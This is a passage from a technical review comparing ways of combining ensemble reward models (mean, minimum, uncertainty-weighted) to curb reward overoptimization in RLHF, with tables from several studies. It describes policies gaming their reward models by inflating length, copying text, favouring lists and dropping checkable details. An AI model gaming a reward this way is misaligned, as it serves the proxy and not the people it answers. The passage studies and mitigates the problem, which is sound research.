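|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
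| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat a single model in every row but trailed the mean in five of the six, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. On Helpfulness with the largest members, its gain over a single model was only about a third of the mean's. The exception was the smallest TL;DR members, where both conservative rules slightly beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem there. The published figures have no margins of error, so the consistency across rows is more convincing than any one gap.

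The minimum trailed the mean by less with fine-tuning ensembles than with pretraining ensembles. On TL;DR with the largest members, the mean's lead in average reward was 0.057 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 0.096 for the pretraining ensemble. The gap was also smaller with fine-tuning ensembles for the middle-sized TL;DR members and for all three sizes on Helpfulness. This fits the formula for correlated errors. The minimum still scored higher with pretraining ensembles than with fine-tuning ensembles, because their more varied members provided better information. With the smallest fine-tuning ensemble on Helpfulness, the minimum won 72.5% of comparisons, no better than a single model's 72.7%.

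### Training with PPO

The case for the minimum is stronger in reinforcement learning, at least with simulated preferences. In experiments by Coste and colleagues without a KL penalty, worst-case optimization (WCO), which takes the minimum, and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) reached higher final gold scores than the mean or a single model, although some overoptimization remained. A KL weight of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, at which the policy improved much less. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a KL weight of 0.1, ten times the weight that worked well for WCO and UWO.

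The rules' win rates also differ more clearly under PPO than in best-of-n. With members of 7 million parameters and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons against policies trained on single members, while WCO won 57.9% and UWO 59.0%. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, UWO won 63.1% and the mean 56.2%. These differences are large enough to matter, but each setting used only one ensemble. Coste and colleagues repeated PPO with new seeds, which shows how much the training run varies but not how the comparison would change with five new reward models.

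In a run of 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.01, which tested whether the benefit was temporary, the ensembles' gold scores stayed near their best level. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and ensembles of five did about as well as ensembles of four. Adding members makes the minimum more pessimistic, but this did no visible harm here.

Eisenstein and colleagues published reinforcement-learning results for the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, but not for the minimum. Their published numbers therefore support their conclusion about the minimum only for best-of-n. The closest substitute is the mean minus one standard deviation ("Mean − SD" in the table), which for five independent members subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations, a little less than the minimum does. The table shows the T5 judge's average reward on Helpfulness for policies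 trained on the smallest members.

| KL weight β | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean − SD | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Every column falls when β drops from 0.05 to 0.025, so all of these policies overoptimized. At the lowest β, the choice of ensemble members mattered more than the choice of rule. Replacing the fine-tuning ensemble with the pretraining ensemble raised the result under the mean by 1.18. Replacing the mean with the more cautious rule raised the result by 0.20 for the fine-tuning ensemble and lowered it by 0.58 for the pretraining ensemble.

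The judge may have made these results look better than they were. It was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models in the ensemble, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with the PaLM 2 judge, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

### Later comparisons

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses WCO as a baseline for a method called BSPO. BSPO trains the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict their next tokens. When the policy produces a token that this model gives a probability below 0.0001, BSPO assigns a very low value to the result, so the policy learns to avoid text unlike the reward model's training data.

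Their WCO and UWO ensembles each had four members that differed only by seed, and WCO took the minimum of the raw scores. In the experiments with simulated preferences, the members had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and the policy had 7 billion. The paper lists both ensembles among the methods that still overoptimized in this setting. The next experiment trained on a real preference dataset and used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare the policies. The table shows how often each policy beat the model it started from.

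| Training steps | PPO with one reward model | WCO | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 50.8% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| 158 | 46.8% | 51.8% | 61.5% |

WCO avoided the decline of ordinary PPO but ended only slightly better than the starting model. The learned reward rose throughout training under all three methods, so the small gain doesn't look like underoptimization from a flat reward. Training seems to have raised the minimum in ways that did little for quality. WCO's drop of 1.4 points between checkpoints may be chance, since confirming a difference that small would take several thousand comparisons. The experiment had no policy trained on the mean, so it can't show whether the minimum was the problem or whether any ensemble would have stalled.

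In the simulated experiments, WCO also produced shorter responses than UWO or ordinary PPO, both of which approached the maximum length. Dai and colleagues attribute this to WCO's conservatism. A KL penalty also shortened responses, so WCO's may be shorter only because its policy moved less from its starting point.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* compares two ways to build the ensemble and takes the minimum in both. One uses three separate reward models, and the other uses three scoring heads on a shared network that continues to train along with them. With 25% label noise and 1.3-billion-parameter members, both prevented the overoptimization seen with a single reward model and reached similar gold scores. The paper uses three members on the grounds that earlier work found no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from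 the fourth.

Three separate models needed at least three epochs of training each to prevent overoptimization, while one epoch was enough for the shared network. Longer training makes members more accurate, but it can also change their score scales and how much they disagree, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Both ensembles use the minimum of the raw scores, and there is no comparison with the mean in reinforcement learning.

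*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its pipeline broadly follows that of Coste and colleagues, with the same instruction data, 3,000 PPO steps and a KL weight of 0.01, but its reward models learn from human preferences. Fu and Xue trained ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds and combined them by the mean, WCO and UWO. They compared the policy from each method with policies trained on their own reward model, a single network made by averaging several specialized subnetworks, called experts, after training. GPT-4.1 nano judged the responses, and most comparisons ended in ties.

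| Ensemble rule | Wins and losses against the four-expert version | Wins and losses against the six-expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.1%, 11.8% | 17.6%, 22.0% |
| UWO | 9.6%, 16.5% | 13.7%, 23.9% |
| WCO | 9.6%, 27.0% | 11.5%, 28.3% |

The mean did best against both opponents and WCO did worst. This evidence is indirect, because a policy can do worse than a rival against a shared opponent and still beat that rival head to head. But the gap is wide, and the methods rank in the same order against both opponents.

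Fu and Xue shifted every method's scores to start at zero, but they don't specify whether they did so before combining the members. Shifting only the combined score would leave the members' offsets in place, so unequal offsets could have contributed to WCO's poor result. In a separate test on Helpfulness comparisons, the mean ordered 55.0% of pairs correctly, WCO 54.8% and UWO 54.6%. A single model ordered only 44.6% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so the members in that test were weak.

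The minimum did better than the mean in the medical experiments of Montero and colleagues. However, each reward in those experiments measured a separate criterion, and a response that fails one may deserve a low score even if it meets the others.

### Why the results differ

Whether labels are simulated or human may affect how the minimum compares with the mean. Simulated labels come from one neural network, whose preferences may be easier for another network to learn than those of many people. If simulated labels make the ensemble members' errors more independent, they would favour the minimum. Fu and Xue's results suggest this, since WCO, which uses the minimum, did badly with human labels in a similar pipeline. But Fu and Xue also changed the base model, the number of members and the judge. No experiment has trained otherwise identical ensembles on both kinds of labels and compared the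 minimum with the mean.

Coste and colleagues isolated the effect of label noise by running the same experiment with and without reversed labels. Noise made the mean overoptimize in best-of-n and raised the KL weight it needed in PPO. But noise can't explain the whole disagreement. Human labels are noisy too, and even the larger T5 judge ordered only 71.5% of held-out Helpfulness pairs correctly, yet the mean beat the minimum there at every size. The type of noise may matter, because random reversals affect obvious and close comparisons equally, while people disagree mostly about close ones.

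**Diversity of the members.** Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of diversity by changing the pretraining seed. More diverse members improved the results but usually increased the mean's lead over the minimum. The members in the simulated study shared a pretrained model, which should have reduced the minimum's disadvantage. But the minimum trailed the mean on Helpfulness even with fine-tuning ensembles, so diversity is at most part of the explanation.

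Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so scores recorded during one run could misrepresent the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The 10,000-step run by Coste and colleagues makes it less likely that they stopped before overoptimization began, but it covers only one KL weight. No experiment has compared the two ways of measuring the trade-off on the same ensembles. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so convergence can't explain any difference there.

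The simulated study searched much further in best-of-n than the human-preference experiment. The bound on KL divergence is 8.4 for 12,500 samples, compared with 3.2 for 64 and 2.5 for 32. Stronger selection finds more responses that one member badly overrates, and the minimum should help most with those. In the simulated study, performance with the mean did start to decline as n grew. Nobody has extended the human-preference experiment to a similar n to see whether the minimum would overtake the mean.

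Uncorrected offsets would normally hurt the minimum, yet the minimum did better in the study that describes no correction, so offsets alone can't explain the disagreement. The win rates also rule out the possibility that one member set the minimum on every response in the noisy best-of-n test. If it had, WCO would have chosen the same answers as that member and tied with it, for a 50% win rate. Given the average of 58.3% against all five opponents, this would require a standard deviation of at least 4 points, but Coste and colleagues report 0.8. Smaller offsets could still have affected the result, and no experiment has compared the minimum with and without a correction on the same members.

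The minimum didn't consistently do better with smaller ensemble members. Its one win over the mean in the human-preference table came with the smallest models, but the smallest members gave it no such advantage on Helpfulness. The simulated study used members as small as 7 million parameters. In PPO with simulated preferences, UWO, another cautious rule, led the mean by 8 points with the smallest members and by 7 with the largest, so it didn't need small members to help.

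### Errors that every member shares

Taking the minimum protects against an overrated response only if at least one reward model in the ensemble gives it a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' outputs with the human preference data to look for cases where none would.

- **Lists.** On Helpfulness, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members used alone.
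- **Length and copying.** On TL;DR, the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the longest passage copied from the original post. People had only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying.
- **Missing details.** On the factual task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary has fewer claims that can be wrong.

These tests used pretraining ensembles, the more diverse kind, and averaged the members' scores. Taking the minimum would probably not have helped much with length, since each member also produced longer summaries when used alone. It might have limited the lists, because two members pushed the policy towards them much less, but the paper does not report these tests with the minimum.

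The members may agree partly because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. As the policy moves into unfamiliar text, the members can all extend the same pattern too far. Dai and colleagues found that, in one run, their reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the new response contained only familiar tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained unfamiliar ones. They did not measure how often four members made the same mistake.

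When members agree on an exploit but disagree about a real improvement, the minimum can be worse than the mean. Suppose five members score an improvement that deserves 2.5, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. They all overrate an overlong response that deserves 0 by 2 points, and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The expected mean is 2.5 for the improvement and 2.0 for the exploit, but the expected minimum is 1.34 for the improvement and 1.77 for the exploit, so the minimum favours the exploit.

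Ensemble members can also all fail to detect the same error. Coste and colleagues published sample answers to a request for the closest airport to Seattle. After PPO, the WCO and UWO policies both named Seattle-Tacoma, which is about 14 miles from downtown, but gave its distance as 43 and 70 miles respectively. The policy trained on the mean named Boeing Field, which is in Seattle, and gave its distance as 35 miles. The members had 44 million parameters each and came from the same pretrained model, so probably none of them had learned enough to detect that the distances were wrong.
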